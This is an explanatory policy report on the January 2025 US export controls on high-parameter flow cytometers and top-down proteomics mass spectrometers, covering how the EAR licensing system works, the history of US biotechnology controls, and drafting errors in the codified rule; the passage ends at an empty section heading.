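# The January 2025 US export controls on laboratory equipment that generates biological data for AI

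## What export controls are and what biological AI models learn from

On 16 January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licenses to export two kinds of laboratory instrument to many countries: high-parameter flow cytometers, which measure many features of single cells, and mass spectrometers specially designed to analyze whole proteins. BIS is the part of the Department of Commerce that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses. One of its stated reasons for the new requirement was that these instruments generate large biological datasets on which other countries could train AI systems for military use.

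The rule itself, *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology To Address Dual Use Concerns About Biotechnology* (2025), lists the uses BIS had in mind: human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, synthetic materials modeled on biological ones, and "possibly biological weapons". The press release from the day before, *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025), does not mention biological weapons. It refers to evidence that "certain countries" want to exploit these techniques for military advantage, but does not name the countries or describe the evidence. BIS also acknowledged that the same instruments serve medicine, agriculture and energy research, which is what "dual use" means here.

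The rule was an interim final rule, so it took effect at once and the public could comment afterwards, until 17 March 2025.

### How a US export control works

BIS made the change by amending the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), its rules on which goods, software and technology need a license and for which destinations. The EAR centers on a long list of items, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). *Part 738* of the EAR explains how to read these numbers. The first digit gives one of ten categories, from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace (9). The letter gives the type of item, such as A for equipment, D for software and E for technology. The last three digits show the main reason for the control, with 000 to 099 for national security, the 300s for chemical and biological weapons, and 990 to 999 for anti-terrorism and a few lesser grounds.

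The rule created two entries, 3A069 for the instruments and 3E069 for the technology to develop or produce them. The code 3A069 denotes equipment in the electronics category that BIS controls for national security. BIS says the instruments, including cytometers, were already in that category under 3A999, an entry for miscellaneous equipment whose own terms require a license only for North Korea, Iraq and Pakistan. BIS also cites regional stability and anti-terrorism as reasons for the new entries, but not chemical and biological weapons, which fits the order of the list in the rule.

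Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the reasons for control and the destination. BIS keeps a grid called the Commerce Country Chart, with countries down the side and reasons for control across the top. An X in a cell means that the exporter needs a license. *Part 738* gives an invented example in which an exporter wants to send a $10,000 item to Chad. The item's entry refers to two columns of the chart, NS Column 2 (national security) and AT Column 1 (anti-terrorism). Chad has an X only in the NS column, so the exporter needs a license unless a license exception applies. The exception for low-value shipments does not apply, because the entry caps it at $5,000. Another exception, for shipments to a broad set of countries called Country Group B, is available for the entry, so the exporter then checks its conditions. Since 3A069 refers to the same two columns, someone shipping a controlled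 cytometer to Chad would go through nearly the same steps. The chart does not include the regional stability requirement for these instruments, which BIS wrote into 3A069 itself.

Country Group A:1 contains most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about forty states to coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. Group D:1 covers countries of national security concern, D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo, and E covers those that the United States embargoes or designates as supporters of terrorism. China is in both D:1 and D:5.

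When an exporter applies, BIS and other departments review the application either case by case or under a presumption of denial, which means they refuse it unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve it. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. A two-month wait may matter to a laboratory choosing between an American instrument and a foreign one, even if approval is likely.

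A license exception avoids the wait by giving exporters standing permission to export without applying for a license if the shipment meets stated conditions. An exporter who uses an exception certifies that the shipment meets them. Under *Part 740*, BIS can suspend or revoke any exception without notice and order back a shipment that is already on its way. The two exceptions that matter for this rule are GBS, for Country Group B, and TSR, for technology. Under TSR, the recipient must first promise in writing not to pass the technology on to certain destinations.

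Part of the cytometer entry and all of the mass spectrometer entry cover only items that are "specially designed" for a stated purpose. Under BIS's definition in the EAR, an item qualifies if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that the entry describes. A general-purpose machine that can serve the stated purpose is therefore harder to classify than one developed for it.

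### Reexports, deemed exports and the status of the data

US export controls still apply to an item after it has left the country. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and BIS's *Part 734* treats US-origin goods as subject to the EAR wherever they are. If a university in Brazil sells its American cytometer to a buyer in China, the university needs whatever license a US exporter would need. A sale within one country can also be controlled, as an "in-country transfer", because the user has changed.

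The EAR also covers some foreign-made goods. In most cases, it covers a foreign instrument if controlled US parts make up more than a quarter of its value, or more than a tenth if it is going to a Group E country. It can also cover an instrument that a foreign factory builds directly from certain US technology, if the instrument is a type BIS controls for national security and is going to a country in Group D:1 or E. The technology in 3E069 appears to qualify, since TSR requires a written promise for it. But an instrument that a company designs and builds abroad, with its own technology and few US parts, is not subject to the EAR.

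A "deemed export" is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States. The EAR treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even though nothing crosses a border. Showing someone a design drawing or having a conversation can count as a release. The rule does not apply to naturalized citizens or US permanent residents, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*.

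The controls do not require a Chinese doctoral student in Boston to get a license to run a spectral cytometer. BIS says in *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items*, guidance written around older controls on pathogens and fermenters, that operating a controlled machine, or learning to operate it, is not a deemed export. Under the EAR, technology for "use" must cover all of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Entry 3E069 is narrower still and covers only the technology to develop or produce the instruments. It affects engineers at instrument makers and the occasional academic group that builds its own instruments.

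Universities also have an exclusion for fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It removes technology and software from the scope of the EAR, but not physical goods, so a professor who ships a controlled cytometer to a partner laboratory abroad cannot rely on it, even if the project is open.

The EAR mostly does not control the measurements an instrument produces, even though BIS's worry is about data. *Technology Definitions*, from a Pentagon office called the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), reprints the relevant definition, under which "technology" is information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. A table of protein levels in a million immune cells does not show how to build a cytometer. *Part 734* adds that information outside the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR, and neither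 is anything already published. Measurements could still count as technology if someone needed them to produce some other controlled item, such as a listed pathogen, but that would depend on their content, not on the machine that made them. It seems a foreign laboratory could therefore have its cells measured on an instrument in the United States and receive the results by email without needing a license under either new entry. Other laws may restrict such a transfer, particularly for human data.

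### What biological AI models learn from

The rule mentions "biological design tools", which are AI models that learn from biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological systems. These models learn from quite different kinds of data, only some of which the controlled instruments produce.

| Kind of data | What one record holds | Main instruments | Covered by 3A069? |
|---|---|---|---|
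| Sequences | The order of letters in a stretch of DNA, or of amino acids in a protein | DNA sequencers | No |
| Structures | The positions of the atoms in a folded protein | X-ray diffraction equipment, cryo-electron microscopes, nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometers | No |
| Measurements of cells | Amounts of proteins or RNA in a cell or sample, or an image of a cell | Flow cytometers, mass spectrometers, DNA sequencers, microscopes | Some cytometers and mass spectrometers |
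| Labeled experiments | A variant of a protein or gene, paired with its measured effect | Cell sorters used with DNA sequencers, plate readers, binding-assay instruments | Some cell sorters |

Sequences are the most plentiful, and a model can learn from them without anyone having marked them up. During training the computer hides part of a sequence and the model predicts the missing letters from the rest. Over millions of natural proteins it picks up which combinations evolution has tolerated. Researchers can then score a mutation by comparing two probabilities that the model assigns at the same position:

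score = log p(mutant letter) − log p(original letter)

A strongly negative score marks a change that would be unusual in nature, and often a harmful one. Sequence databases are largely public.

Protein structures are scarcer, because determining one can take a laboratory months. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, learned from large sequence collections and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories had been filling since 1971. It would have had little to learn from without that archive. AlphaFold 2 is probably the best example of data making a biological capability possible, but neither of the controlled instruments was the main source of its data.

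Measurements of cells show what a cell is doing, which its genome alone does not reveal, since a skin cell and a nerve cell in one person carry nearly the same DNA. Flow cytometry produces a table with a row for each cell and a column for each protein the researchers chose to mark. A model can learn from these tables to tell cell types apart or to predict how a cell responds to a drug. Mass spectrometry of whole proteins, called top-down proteomics, shows which chemically modified forms of a protein are present. Cells make many of these modifications after building the protein. The largest single-cell collections do not depend on the controlled machines, because they consist of counts of RNA molecules made with DNA sequencers.

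Labeled experiments provide the most direct data on the property a designer cares about. Suppose the aim is an antibody that binds more tightly to its target. Researchers make thousands of variants, arrange for each cell in a culture to display one of them, and add the target with a fluorescent dye attached. Cells whose variant binds well glow more brightly. A cell sorter (a cytometer that also separates cells) divides them by brightness, and a sequencer identifies the variants in each group. The resulting data pair each variant's sequence with its measured binding, and researchers train a model to predict binding from sequence. Sequences alone are a poor substitute because evolution never selected for binding to this particular target. An experiment like this usually needs only one or two colors of dye, so a much simpler sorter than the ones BIS controls is often enough.

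### The four inputs and the point where the rule acts

Building an AI model takes data, computing power, algorithms and skilled people. The best-known US controls on AI restrict access to computing power. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, describes the limits on advanced chips as a way to keep China from developing AI-powered military systems. Algorithms are hard to control because researchers publish so many, and published software is generally outside the EAR. Skilled people learn much of what they know in ordinary university courses, which the EAR also does not cover.

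The laboratory equipment rule acts on data indirectly. BIS restricted machines that make new data, but did not restrict datasets or models. One can call this approach data-generation control.

Datasets differ from chips in a way that seems important. A chip in use for one training run is unavailable for another, so a developer with fewer chips can do less. But once a laboratory publishes a dataset, any number of developers can train on it, including those who could never have bought the instrument that produced it. Denying a laboratory a cytometer therefore prevents only the data that laboratory would have made with it.

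Restricting the equipment that makes data can limit what biological AI can do only if the capability in question depends on the kind of data the equipment produces and existing collections do not already supply enough of it. The developer must also be unable to buy a comparable instrument from a non-US maker or pay someone else for the measurements. If more computing power or a better algorithm can make up for the missing data, the restriction may only make the capability more expensive to develop. Export licenses govern new shipments, so a cytometer that a laboratory in Shanghai installed in 2024 can go on producing data for years.

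## US biotechnology export controls before the rule, 2018 to 2024

Before 2025, US export controls on biotechnology mostly covered pathogens, toxins and the equipment for making them in quantity, which does not include cytometers. BIS came to control cytometers after a 2018 law required the government to look for emerging technologies worth controlling, and after officials and members of Congress began to treat biological data as a security matter in its own right. The change was not steady, and one of the last steps before the 2025 rule was partly a move away from tighter controls.

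### The Australia Group and the logic of controlling production

Most of the older controls come from the Australia Group, an informal forum in which governments agree on which exports to license. Australia proposed the group in response to Iraq's use of chemical weapons in its war with Iran. According to the group, 15 countries and the European Commission first met in Brussels in June 1985. The members began by controlling chemicals. They added biological agents in the early 1990s, after evidence emerged that weapons programs had diverted dual-use materials, according to a chapter by the group's secretariat in the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*. The group now includes 42 countries and the European Union, but not China.

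The Australia Group issues no licenses itself. Each member writes the common lists into its own law and, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Update to the Australia Group's Common Control List*, is expected to refuse a license when there is concern that an item might go to a weapons program. Separate lists cover chemical precursors, human and animal pathogens and toxins, plant pathogens, and equipment. The United States puts most of the biological equipment in one entry, 2B352, which it controls because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons. BIS reprinted the full entry in an April 2023 proposed rule. The items in it correspond fairly closely to the work involved in a weapons program.

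| Step | Equipment in 2B352 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Growing the agent | Fermenters that do not leak aerosols | 20 liters or more |
| Concentrating it | Sterilizable centrifugal separators | More than 100 liters an hour |
| Drying it | Sterilizable spray dryers | Particles of 10 micrometers or less, within a range of capacities |
| Testing it on animals | Nose-only aerosol exposure equipment | Room for 12 or more rodents |
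| Spreading it | Spraying systems for aircraft or drones | Droplets under 50 micrometers, more than 2 liters a minute |

The controls cover only equipment that meets certain thresholds, because brewers, vaccine makers and food companies also use fermenters and dryers. One commenter on a later BIS proposal pointed out that weapons work needs much the same equipment as vaccine, drug and food production. A control on every fermenter would have been unworkable, so the members picked features that matter more to someone handling a dangerous organism in bulk, such as volume, containment and the ability to sterilize the machine without taking it apart. Particles of 10 micrometers or less matter because people can inhale them.

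This approach has some advantages. A weapon meant to kill many people requires a large quantity of agent, and the large fermenters used to produce it, unlike software, cannot be downloaded. Licensing officers can also judge the risk a machine poses by asking whether the buyer has a plausible need for its capacity. But a small program can stay under the thresholds, and the list does little about a state that builds its own equipment.

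Nearly everything in the table handles the agent itself. The exposure equipment is a partial exception because it mainly produces knowledge about how well an aerosol infects or poisons an animal. But that knowledge is still about a weapon or a defense against one. An instrument that measures proteins on immune cells is much less directly related to weapons.

The members also update the lists by adding and removing items. BIS (2023) followed the group's decisions in adding four marine toxins that new synthesis methods had made easier to obtain, and in removing cholera toxin. Biomedical researchers had come to use cholera toxin widely, and BIS judged that the control's burden on research and public health was no longer justified.

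### Section 1758 and "emerging" technologies

The Export Control Reform Act became law in August 2018 as part of the annual defense bill. Section 1758 of the act requires an ongoing process across several departments to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that older controls do not cover. Congress did not define "emerging" or "foundational," and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eventually stopped distinguishing between them and used the term "Section 1758 technologies" instead.

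The section requires officials to consider how far foreign countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would effectively limit its spread abroad. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment. Once they identify a technology, BIS must at minimum require a license for countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The State Department must propose the same control to the relevant international group. If the group has not adopted it after three years, the agency may decide whether national security still warrants a US-only control.

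BIS does not have to require a license for the sale of a finished item that the American seller generally offers to its customers. This exception seems to cover laboratory instruments sold from a catalog, such as cytometers, though BIS can still control them.

BIS's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) asked for comment on 14 broad categories. The first was biotechnology, with nanobiology, synthetic biology, genetic engineering and "neurotech" as examples. The second was AI, and brain-computer interfaces had their own category. The notice did not mention cytometry, proteomics or biological data. Exporters could already sell most of what it described almost anywhere, except to embargoed countries, supporters of terrorism and certain restricted users, or for certain restricted uses. BIS received 36 comments on biotechnology.

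The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, later criticized the Commerce Department for not drawing up the lists of technologies that the commission thought the law required, according to *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A BIS press release, *Commerce Identifies Emerging Technology, Expands Controls On Exports Of Software* (2021), reported controls on 37 technologies since 2018. All but one of these had come through international groups. Both accounts can be right, because BIS was adding controls, mostly ones its partners had agreed to, without producing the general list that the commission wanted.

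### From organisms to sequences

The press release accompanied a control on software for nucleic acid synthesizers, machines that assemble DNA or RNA from chemical building blocks. Entry 2B352 already covered the machines themselves if they were at least partly automated and designed to make continuous stretches of more than 1,500 letters with error rates under 5 percent. The new entry covered software that was designed for those machines and could design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2021) that someone could use such software to generate a pathogen or toxin without first having to acquire the controlled organism or its genes.

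The control on synthesizer software was a step toward controlling information. The older lists were based on the assumption that a weapons program has to obtain a dangerous organism, but with synthesis, a sequence file may be enough. The control still applied only to software that operates a production machine, however, and the danger BIS described was the physical pathogen that could be produced.

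One commenter on the software proposal argued that section 1758 covers only "technology" in the narrow export-law sense of technical information, so BIS could not use it to control software or equipment. BIS disagreed, reasoning that related provisions use "technologies" for goods and software as well. On that reading, BIS can treat a laboratory instrument as an emerging technology.

Another commenter objected to the words "capable of", because an exporter might not know that a product could do something it was never designed to do. BIS replied that a control limited to software designed to generate pathogens would have been "far too narrow". This seems right to me as a matter of drafting, because hardly anyone markets software for that purpose.

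### The peptide synthesizer proposal

Peptide synthesizers make short proteins by joining amino acids one at a time into a chain, much as nucleic acid synthesizers make DNA. BIS first asked about controlling them in September 2022 and proposed a control in April 2023. The proposed control would have covered machines that were at least partly automated, could make chains of more than 75 amino acids, and could produce 100 milligrams at 75 percent purity or better in one run.

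The concern was that peptide synthesizers could be used to make toxins. Standard chemistry reliably makes chains of around 50 amino acids, but newer instruments had passed 100. Most of the protein toxins on the US control list are longer than 100, with an average of about 300. The main exception is the conotoxins, which have 10 to 100. The proposed threshold of 75 amino acids was therefore between what ordinary machines did routinely and what the newest ones could do, and well below the length of most of the listed toxins.

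BIS had received five comments on its 2022 notice. One said that the machines could not make any toxins except conotoxins, and could not make even alpha-conotoxins in quantities large enough for a serious attack. BIS accepted the first point but believed that current machines could make enough toxin to kill and sicken people. Others noted that chemists can make the same toxins by hand, and that most large-scale production was manual. BIS said this might deserve further study but was no reason to drop the proposed control.

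A common complaint was that the United States should not act alone, since customers would buy from Europe, where the machines were unrestricted. BIS answered that it would seek agreement with its partners but could proceed without them if necessary. Nobody commented on the 2023 proposal. BIS waited until the Australia Group agreed to a control at its 2024 plenary meeting in Paris, and issued the final rule on 23 December 2024 (BIS, 2024).

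The final control dropped the proposal's criteria for chain length and purity. It covers automated machines that can make 1 millimole or more of peptide, counting all the vessels that run in parallel. For a chain of 75 amino acids, which weighs roughly 8,250 grams per mole, 1 millimole is a little over 8 grams, or about 80 times the 100 milligrams in the proposal. Compared with the proposal, the final control could leave out research machines that make small amounts of very long chains and cover large machines that make only short ones.

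So the international version went back to controlling by quantity, as the 20-liter fermenter control does, whereas the 2023 proposal had put more weight on what the most advanced machines could do. This is some evidence against a steady shift from controlling production to controlling knowledge, because when BIS took a biotechnology instrument through the full process, the result was a fairly traditional control.

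### Brain-computer interfaces and military advantage

The inquiry into brain-computer interfaces departed further from the old pattern because it did not start from a biological weapon. These devices record brain signals and translate them into commands for a machine, and some also send information back to the brain. In October 2021, BIS (2021) asked whether they could give the United States or an adversary "a qualitative military or intelligence advantage". It had in mind soldiers who make better decisions or work more closely with crewed and uncrewed systems. It also acknowledged the technology's limits, citing an estimate that 15 to 30 percent of people cannot produce signals strong enough to operate one of these interfaces.

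BIS asked, among other things, whether the United States led the field, whether foreign companies already sold such devices, and how progress in AI would affect the devices. Comments on the 2018 notice had already addressed some of these questions. One respondent reported that the technology was available inside and outside the Wassenaar countries. Another feared that strict controls would drive research abroad, and cited the damage that earlier controls had done to the US commercial satellite industry.

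The 2021 request for comments on brain-computer interfaces drew 18 responses. Most described the technology as a medical aid for paralyzed patients and opposed controls, according to BIS's *Brain Computer Interface (BCI) Two-Day Hybrid Conference at the Department of Commerce* (2023). BIS thought the responses too few to settle the matter and announced a February 2023 meeting to gather more information.

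In January 2025, BIS again raised brain-machine interfaces, this time as one of the military applications it gave as a reason for controlling laboratory instruments. It had asked in 2021 whether to control the interfaces themselves, but the 2025 rule controlled equipment whose data might help train an AI system that might help develop one. Each added step makes it harder to tell which exports matter, and an official reviewing a license application has less information to judge by than when the export is a fermenter.

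### How biological data became a security matter

Executive Order 14081, which President Biden signed in September 2022, was mainly a plan to promote American biotechnology and biomanufacturing. As BIS recalled in the January 2025 rule, it also called for protecting the country from foreign adversaries that might acquire "technologies and data" that threaten national security. The mention of data matters because the Australia Group lists address the risk that a buyer will obtain a culture or a machine, while the order also covered the acquisition of data.

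BIS also quoted the 2024 Annual Threat Assessment, the US intelligence agencies' yearly public report, which warns that AI and biotechnology are spreading quickly and that their combination could lead to "the rapid development of asymmetric threats". The quoted passage does not mention cytometers, mass spectrometers or training data, so it supports the view that the field is dangerous but does not show that controls should target these instruments.

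Concern about China was more specific, but it centered on human genetic data. In February 2021 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates US defenses against foreign spying, warned that China was collecting large sets of genetic and health data from the United States and other countries. In March 2023 BIS added units of the Chinese genomics company BGI to its Entity List, a list of organizations that exporters need extra licenses to supply. BIS cited, among other reasons, the risk that the units' collection and analysis of genetic data would benefit China's military. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed the BIOSECURE Act, which would have kept federal money away from BGI and several other Chinese biotechnology companies, but the bill did not become law that year.

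These episodes persuaded policymakers in Washington that a large biological dataset could be a strategic asset even if nobody had made a weapon from it. That made it easier to ask which machines produce such datasets. The episodes do not directly explain a control on cytometers, however. The data came largely from DNA sequencers, and much of the alarm was about Chinese access to Americans' records. Restricting cytometer sales to China addresses neither issue.

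### The instruments on 15 January 2025

BIS took 27 months to move the peptide control from first notice to final rule. Just 24 days later, it issued the rule on cytometers and mass spectrometers without first proposing it. BIS based this rule on general powers in other sections of the 2018 act rather than on section 1758, so it did not have to hold a prior comment period or consider foreign development and the effectiveness of the control, as section 1758 requires.

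BIS says the instruments were classified under entry 3A999 before the January 2025 rule. That entry covered an odd mix of equipment, much of it with nuclear uses, including frequency changers, flash x-ray machines, pulse amplifiers, precise timing devices, mass spectrometers, and "chromatography and spectrometry analytical instruments" that no other entry covered. It did not name flow cytometers, which fit only if they count as spectrometry instruments. The classification made no practical difference for sales to China, because 3A999 items did not need a license and unlisted items ordinarily needed none either.

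The remaining restrictions depended on the buyer and the purpose. An exporter still needed a license to supply an organization on the Entity List, or for certain weapons-related uses. On 15 January 2025, an American company that wanted to sell a sealed 20-liter fermenter to a university in Shanghai had to apply to BIS for a license, but it could ship the same university a spectral cytometer with 50 detectors without one.

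## The rule of January 2025: what needs a license and for where

A day later, on 16 January 2025, the same company needed a license for the cytometer as well, and could expect BIS to refuse it. The rule behind this is about five pages long in the Federal Register and amends the four parts of the EAR that contain the license exceptions, the licensing policies, the duty to file export data and the control list.

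### BIS's reasons

BIS names four military uses for AI trained on the instruments' data: human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, biologically inspired materials and biological weapons. It seems to have been less sure of biological weapons, the only use it qualified with "possibly". The four are only examples, since BIS introduced them with the words "not limited to".

BIS's stated concerns go beyond biological weapons, the focus of the older controls on pathogens and fermenters. BIS warns that biotechnology combined with AI could "lower barriers to the design, deployment, and use of novel weapons", but its examples of what "certain countries" are already trying to develop are human performance enhancement and advanced materials derived from biology. BIS does not define human performance enhancement, which usually means making soldiers stronger, more alert or quicker to recover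 through drugs, devices or genetic changes.

The wider aim affects how officials judge an application. For a fermenter, they ask whether the export would make a "material contribution" to chemical or biological weapons, according to BIS's *Control Policy*, the part of the EAR that contains the licensing policies. For a cytometer, they ask whether it would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country. Officials can also apply the weapons test to any item that might be going to a weapons program, but they can deny an application for a cytometer without any link to a weapon.

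BIS was also worried about uses other than training AI. It wrote that the instruments could serve "research and development of concern", and gave the creation of datasets for AI as one example. A military laboratory could use a cytometer to see how a drug affects soldiers' immune cells without training a model. BIS's press release also refers to analyzing large datasets to find "complex patterns" in how molecules, cells and organisms work, which researchers can often do with ordinary statistics. The rule could therefore hinder some military research even if the data did little for AI. BIS does not give an example of a dataset from either instrument that would help with any of the four uses, or estimate how much data a country would need.

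### The instruments and the technology

Entry 3A069 has two paragraphs. The first covers flow cytometers and cell sorters that are "specially designed" for spectral analysis or that contain 26 or more detectors or channels. The second covers liquid chromatography mass spectrometers "specially designed" for top-down proteomic analysis. In these machines, a column separates a liquid mixture so that its molecules reach the spectrometer a few at a time. The entry also covers versions that break the molecules up and measure the fragments' masses.

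A cytometer needs to meet only one of the two tests in the first paragraph. The first test depends on design and sets no minimum number of detectors, so a spectral cytometer with 15 detectors is on the list. The second is a count, so a machine with 26 detectors is on the list whatever its design. BIS did not explain why it chose 26. The entry defines neither "detector" nor "channel", so it is unclear, for example, whether the count includes detectors for scattered light, which indicate a cell's size and texture rather than measure a dye.

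None of these criteria is based on how much data an instrument can produce. The number of detectors affects how many features a laboratory can measure on each cell, but the entry has no threshold for cells per second, and the mass spectrometer paragraph has no numbers. A fast conventional cytometer with 20 detectors might produce more records in a day than a slow spectral one but would still be outside the entry. BIS's description of the data as "high-content" fits the criteria better than its references to large amounts of data.

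The press release describes the second group more broadly, as spectrometers specially designed for proteomics. That would cover many more machines, because most proteomics laboratories cut proteins into peptides before measuring them. The rule's narrower wording determines which machines need a license.

Entry 3E069 covers technology for developing or producing the instruments, but the General Technology Note limits it to technology "required" for the controlled item, meaning the portion peculiarly responsible for its controlled features. A drawing of the optics that spread light across a row of detectors would probably qualify, while a drawing of the cabinet would not. BIS created no matching entry for software, and 3A069 does not mention parts or supplies. A laboratory abroad that already has a controlled cytometer therefore does not need a license under these entries to buy a replacement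 laser or more dyed antibodies, though other entries or restrictions on particular buyers may apply.

### "Specially designed"

The double quotation marks around "specially designed" show that Part 772 of the EAR defines the term. *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, explains this convention.

The definition has two steps. The first covers an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for what the entry describes. Development here means every stage before serial production, from design research to prototype testing. The first step also covers parts, accessories and software for use in or with a listed item. The second step excludes some of these, such as ordinary fasteners or a part equivalent to one already used in an uncontrolled product.

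The second step applies only to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software, so a manufacturer of complete instruments cannot use it. For a complete instrument, the outcome depends entirely on whether development gave the machine properties peculiarly responsible for spectral analysis or for top-down proteomics.

For spectral cytometers this should usually be easy to answer, because the maker has added optics and detectors to record a dye's whole spectrum, and they have little other purpose. Mass spectrometers are harder. Top-down proteomics, which measures whole proteins, takes high resolution, but the same resolution is useful for peptides, drugs and many other molecules, so a maker can argue that it was not specific to top-down work. That argument is weaker if the company also developed a special mode for whole proteins. The buyer's plans do not settle the matter either way,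 because the definition concerns how the machine was developed, so a general-purpose spectrometer does not become controlled when a laboratory uses it for top-down proteomics.

### The exclusion for medical devices

BIS excluded instruments that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized as medical devices through any of three routes. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Section 513 includes a route for new kinds of lower-risk device, and section 515 covers full approval of high-risk devices. The exclusion also covers devices exempt from the 510(k) process.

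A further condition is that the device be on a list manufacturers must file with the FDA under section 510(j), but it is not entirely clear which devices this applies to. *US Enhances Export Controls on High-parameter Flow Cytometers*, by the logistics company PSA BDP, applies it only to the exempt devices, but the rule's wording can also be read as applying it to all of them. The difference is probably small, because makers of authorized devices generally have to list them anyway.

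The exclusion depends on the machine's regulatory status, not on who buys it or why. It doesn't cover a research cytometer that a hospital orders to diagnose leukemia, but it does cover an FDA-cleared clinical machine that an institute buys for research. Approval by a European or Chinese regulator does not count. If a company sells clinical and research-only versions of an instrument, the research version seems to remain controlled, even if most of the hardware is the same.

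### Destinations, exceptions and the presumption of denial

BIS gave three reasons for control. The national security requirement covers every destination outside Country Group A:1. The regional stability requirement applies to Macau and countries in Country Group D:5, and the anti-terrorism requirement applies to a few states, such as North Korea and Syria. The national security requirement already covers all of these destinations, but the other two give BIS further grounds to refuse a license, and the regional stability requirement may also affect the use of license exceptions.

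*Control Policy* describes GBS and TSR as license exceptions only for items controlled for national security reasons. The rule bars GBS, the exception for Country Group B, for destinations subject to the regional stability control in 3A999, which the law firm Baker McKenzie identifies as Iraq and Pakistan. Iraq is not in Group B, so in practice this affects only Pakistan. Group B also includes some countries under a US arms embargo, such as Haiti and Sudan. The rule does not expressly bar GBS for them, but they have a regional stability requirement as well as a national security one, so the exception seems unavailable there too.

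The table shows the result for the instruments, using the membership in BIS's *Country Groups*.

| Destination | Examples | License needed? | Review of an application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A:1 | Germany, India, Japan | No | None |
| Group B, outside A:1 and D:5 | Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Taiwan | Yes, unless the exporter uses GBS (not available for Pakistan) | Case by case |
| Outside A:1, B and D:5 | Kazakhstan, Vietnam | Yes | Case by case |
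| D:5 but not D:1 or E | Haiti, Sudan | Yes, and GBS seems unavailable | Case by case |
| Both D:1 and D:5, Macau, or Group E | China, Russia, Cuba, Iran | Yes | Presumption of denial |

Belarus, Burma, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Venezuela are also in both D:1 and D:5. Group E consists of Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

BIS expressly barred the use of License Exception TSR for 3E069 technology for all of Country Group D:5, Macau, Iraq and Pakistan. A company in Brazil can receive production drawings under TSR, but its written promise must cover all of those places and their nationals.

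The formal license requirement covers Israel, Singapore and Taiwan, although BIS wrote that the controls apply only to destinations that "present a concern of potential misuse or diversion". BIS's description fits the places where the controls are likely to stop a sale. Exporters to Israel, Singapore and Taiwan must still classify the instrument correctly and meet the conditions of GBS. A company that overlooks the new entry and ships without doing so could break the rules on a sale that BIS did not want to prevent.

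### Paragraphs missing from the code

BIS put the presumption of denial in two paragraphs, § 742.4(b)(11) for national security and § 742.6(b)(14) for regional stability. Neither appeared in the codified regulations as BIS intended.

In the first case, BIS instructed the editors of the code to revise a paragraph, but *Control Policy*, in a copy current to 17 January 2026, has an editorial note that the change "could not be incorporated because (b)(11) does not exist". In the second, the paragraph numbers seem to have clashed with those in the AI Diffusion Rule, on advanced chips and the weights of AI models, which BIS had published a day earlier. In *Regional stability*, as the eCFR had it on 8 June 2026, § 742.6(a)(13) and (b)(14) cover AI model weights, and the paragraphs on laboratory equipment do not appear.

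BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and has not enforced it since. But BIS had still not formally removed the rule from the code by mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), so the rule still occupies paragraph numbers meant for a control that BIS does enforce.

Entry 3A069 also wrongly cites § 742.6(a)(12) for the regional stability requirement, instead of the new paragraph, (a)(13). In the current code, (a)(12) lists items that need a license for Pakistan. Entry 3E069, as BIS published it, correctly cites (a)(13), but (a)(13) now covers AI model weights. The eCFR still showed the wrong reference in 3A069 on 12 August 2026.

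The license requirement is unaffected, because the entries themselves state it. The review policy is less clear to someone who reads only the code. For China, § 742.4(b)(7) sets a general policy of approval for civilian buyers with civilian purposes, which is nearly the opposite of a presumption of denial. The Federal Register version is presumably binding, since the code compiles rules that agencies have already issued, and § 742.4 also says that the most restrictive policy prevails when several apply. Even so, a small company without a specialist lawyer could easily misread the policy.

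### Export filings, goods in transit and the expected number of licenses

Exporters must file Electronic Export Information, a record of the goods, their value and the parties, for every 3A069 instrument they send to a country in any part of Group D. That includes Israel, Saudi Arabia and Taiwan, where GBS lets them export without applying for a license. Exporters already had to file for most shipments worth more than $2,500, so the requirement probably changes little for expensive instruments. The separate code may matter more, because BIS expects it to make trade in these instruments easier to track.

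The rule's savings clause let exporters complete a shipment on the old terms until 18 February if the instrument was already aboard a carrier on its way to a port on 16 January 2025, under an actual order. An instrument still in the warehouse did not qualify, even if a Chinese customer had paid for it. An existing contract would not have helped much with a license application either, because BIS generally gives such contracts no special treatment when it reviews national security items.

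BIS estimated that the rule would add about 1,170 license applications a year, roughly 4 percent of the number it processed in 2025. It assumed 29.7 minutes of paperwork for each, or about 580 hours in total. That figure excludes the wait for a decision and the value of any sale that BIS refuses. BIS did not break the estimate down by country, but exports to A:1 countries need no license and exports to most of Group B can use GBS. A large share of the 1,170 were therefore probably applications for exports to China, which BIS generally intended to refuse.

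### Why BIS did not ask for comments first

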